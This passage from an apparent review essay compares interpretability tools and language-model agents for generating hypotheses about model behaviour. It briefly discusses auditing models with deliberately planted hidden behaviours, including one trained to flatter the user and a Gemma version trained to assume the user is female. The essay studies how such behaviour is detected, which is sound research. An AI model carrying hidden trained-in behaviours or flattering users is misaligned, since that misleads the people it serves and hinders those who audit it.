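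These results depend heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. With a helper, text continuation succeeded in 87% of runs on one group of models, while no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group. The test was also somewhat unfavourable to dictionaries. The dictionary came from the original Llama model, before anyone had planted the behaviours, and the agent saw its output for only 50 fixed prompts. A language model had removed entries it classified as low-level, along with groups of entries that had no common theme. This filtering made the output readable but could also have removed an unfamiliar pattern.

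### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy for interpretability tools to find. Narrow training often leaves a concept active in the model even on unrelated prompts, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't fit the prompt. When a model behaves oddly without such training, the cause is more often an ordinary detail of the prompt.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to find and investigate thousands of such behaviours. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code and wrote that a function would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error. After it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30.

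Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. It worked from either the conversation alone or the conversation plus one interpretability tool. The tools were sparse dictionaries, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a short passage of text. None of the tools improved the predictions, whether Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made them.

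The tools' outputs often mentioned both the detail that mattered and the behaviour, but not that the detail caused the behaviour. For changes that affected the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

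This experiment tests how well a tool helps someone judge a hypothesis, but defenders of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues therefore examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In all four, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

One of the four causes was that a model chooses a rhyme word before it writes the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the opposite when they studied rhyming in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Opus may have been trained on text about their discovery, so its correct guess doesn't show that it would have had the idea first.

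### Patterns in text

Dictionaries have done better at finding what distinguishes one group of texts from another. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, compared four ways of proposing what predicts an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks:

- **HypotheSAEs**, their own dictionary method, selects the entries that predict the outcome and has GPT-4o name them.
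- **NLParam** trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units.
- **BERTopic** groups similar texts into topics, which a language model then names.
- **HypoGeniC** shows a language model examples with their outcomes and asks it for hypotheses.

HypotheSAEs selects entries before anyone has named them, so it works only if a name predicts the outcome about as well as the entry does. Suppose the outcome is between 0 and 1. An entry's separation score is the difference between the average outcome for texts that activate the entry and the average for texts that don't. The score of a name is the same difference between texts that fit the name and texts that don't. Movva and colleagues proved that the two scores differ by at most

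δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(share of texts that don't fit the name, share that don't activate the entry).

Precision is the share of texts fitting the name that activate the entry, and recall is the share of texts activating the entry that fit the name. As an invented example, suppose an entry has a separation score of 0.30 and its name fits 10% of texts, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.95. Then δ is 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11, so the name must have a score of at least 0.19. If the precision were only 0.60, δ would be 0.44, which is larger than the entry's score, and the guarantee would be worthless. The guarantee is therefore useful only for entries that somebody can describe accurately.

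Each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each of three collections. Movva and colleagues counted how many were still significant on new texts when they considered all 20 together, so that rewording an idea would not earn extra credit:

| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
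| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Other tests had known answers. In one, the outcome was whether a Wikipedia article belonged to any of five topics. HypotheSAEs identified two of the topics exactly and came close on the other three, for example by proposing highways in New York State when the topic was highways across the Northeast. Two of HypoGeniC's five proposals were unrelated to any of the topics.

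Some of the hypotheses were new in that they added information to earlier findings, but the ideas are familiar. One is that headlines that ask the reader a question get fewer clicks. Earlier researchers had used a language model to find five patterns in the same headlines, and all 15 of the significant HypotheSAEs hypotheses still held after accounting for those five. For the speeches, a longer run produced 33 significant hypotheses, and 28 of them held after accounting for 300 partisan phrases from an earlier study.

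The comparison with HypoGeniC is somewhat uneven. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to write its proposals, a smaller model than the one that named the dictionary entries. It also used at most 20,000 texts, while the dictionary learned from 114,000 speeches and 200,000 reviews. This difference in data partly reflects a real advantage of dictionaries, which can process more text for less money. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 and HypoGeniC cost $11.02.

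Giving the language model a better procedure removes most of the difference, at least on one kind of task. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared one pair of answers at a time, a program grouped similar comments, and Gemini turned each group into a hypothesis. This let the language model cover all the data without reading it all at once. The rival method looked for dictionary entries that one model's answers activated more often than the other's.

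On 500 new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate, and language models rated them about equally interesting. The hypotheses differed mainly in how abstract they were. When a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the language model's hypothesis was that the new version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The dictionary method's hypothesis was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to draw tables.

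Each method also found differences the other missed. Only the language model reported that a retrained version of Qwen gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 496. Only the dictionary method explicitly identified the new Gemini version's greater use of mathematical notation. Researchers had made a version of Gemma assume that the user is female, and both methods missed this. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption hardly ever affected the answers to their prompts, so neither method had the evidence needed to detect it.

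Kempf and colleagues adapted their dictionary method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where the method's hypotheses also ranged from behaviour to formatting. One was that Grok-4 often asks the user for more context, and another was little more than a list of punctuation marks.

### How varied the proposals are

Most of these scores measure whether a source finds a correct answer, not how many different kinds of answer it considers. The count in the HypotheSAEs experiment comes closest to measuring variety because it penalises repetition, but it excludes ideas that failed to predict the outcome. For agents, Bisht and colleagues found that 12 leading models converged on similar hypotheses.

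Overlap between dictionaries is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different text overlapped by 26% to 59%. That is high compared with principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, where the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%. But dictionaries that share a design may also miss the same things.

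In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Evans and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. But together, their work covered a narrower range of topics and moved towards areas with the most data.

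Ríos-García and colleagues cite this as confirmation that machine learning is narrowing the hypotheses scientists pursue. That goes slightly too far, because the study measured the focus of published papers, and two papers on the same topic can test very different hypotheses. Most of the papers also used AI as an analysis tool, well before agents could propose their own hypotheses.

*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that papers that used AI were more novel on average, both in the objects they studied and in how they combined existing ideas, although this depended on how they used it. Both studies can be right, because if a thousand chemists apply the same new method to the same large database, each paper may look novel compared with earlier chemistry while the field as a whole becomes more uniform. Both studies are observational, so scientists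 who adopted AI may already have differed from their colleagues.

If interpretability researchers relied on one popular dictionary or one agent, their field could narrow in the same way. They would first notice this in their choice of networks and tasks, because the kinds of problems a tool handles well become more attractive to study.

### The comparison that is missing

In all of these experiments, a person can state the answer in a sentence, such as "the model flatters the user" or "the headline mentions surprise". For the planted behaviours, somebody wrote that sentence before the game began, so people could certainly have thought of the answer, and language models probably could too. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations concern behaviour and not the model's internal computation. A source could do well on every one of these tasks and still never suggest an algorithm such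 as adding numbers by rotation.

A fairer test would use networks with known internal algorithms, including some that programmers would be unlikely to write. A program could generate unusual algorithms at random and compile each one into a network's weights. Neither people nor agents could then look up the answer or guess it from the task. Human teams, agents and people using a dictionary would each study the same networks, with the same amount of time and the same interventions.

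Researchers would record all the hypotheses from each source before testing any of them, so that they could distinguish two kinds of failure. If the right algorithm never appeared on a source's list, the hypothesis space or the search was too narrow. If it was on the list but a different one was chosen, the testing was at fault. Researchers could also combine the lists and check whether the three sources together covered more algorithms than three teams that all used the same kind of source.

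Each source could submit its explanation as a program, and the researchers could check whether the program predicts the results of new interventions inside the network. The scoring should not depend on how neatly the explanation is described, because that would favour algorithms that are easy to put into words. People would also need a new network each time, since they would already know the answer for one they had investigated before.

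None of the experiments above compares people, dictionaries and agents on the same task. Khan and colleagues supplied part of this comparison with their compiled networks, but they tested only agents, and the programs they compiled consisted of steps that people would choose. Haklay and colleagues compared agents with published human explanations, some of which turned out to be doubtful.
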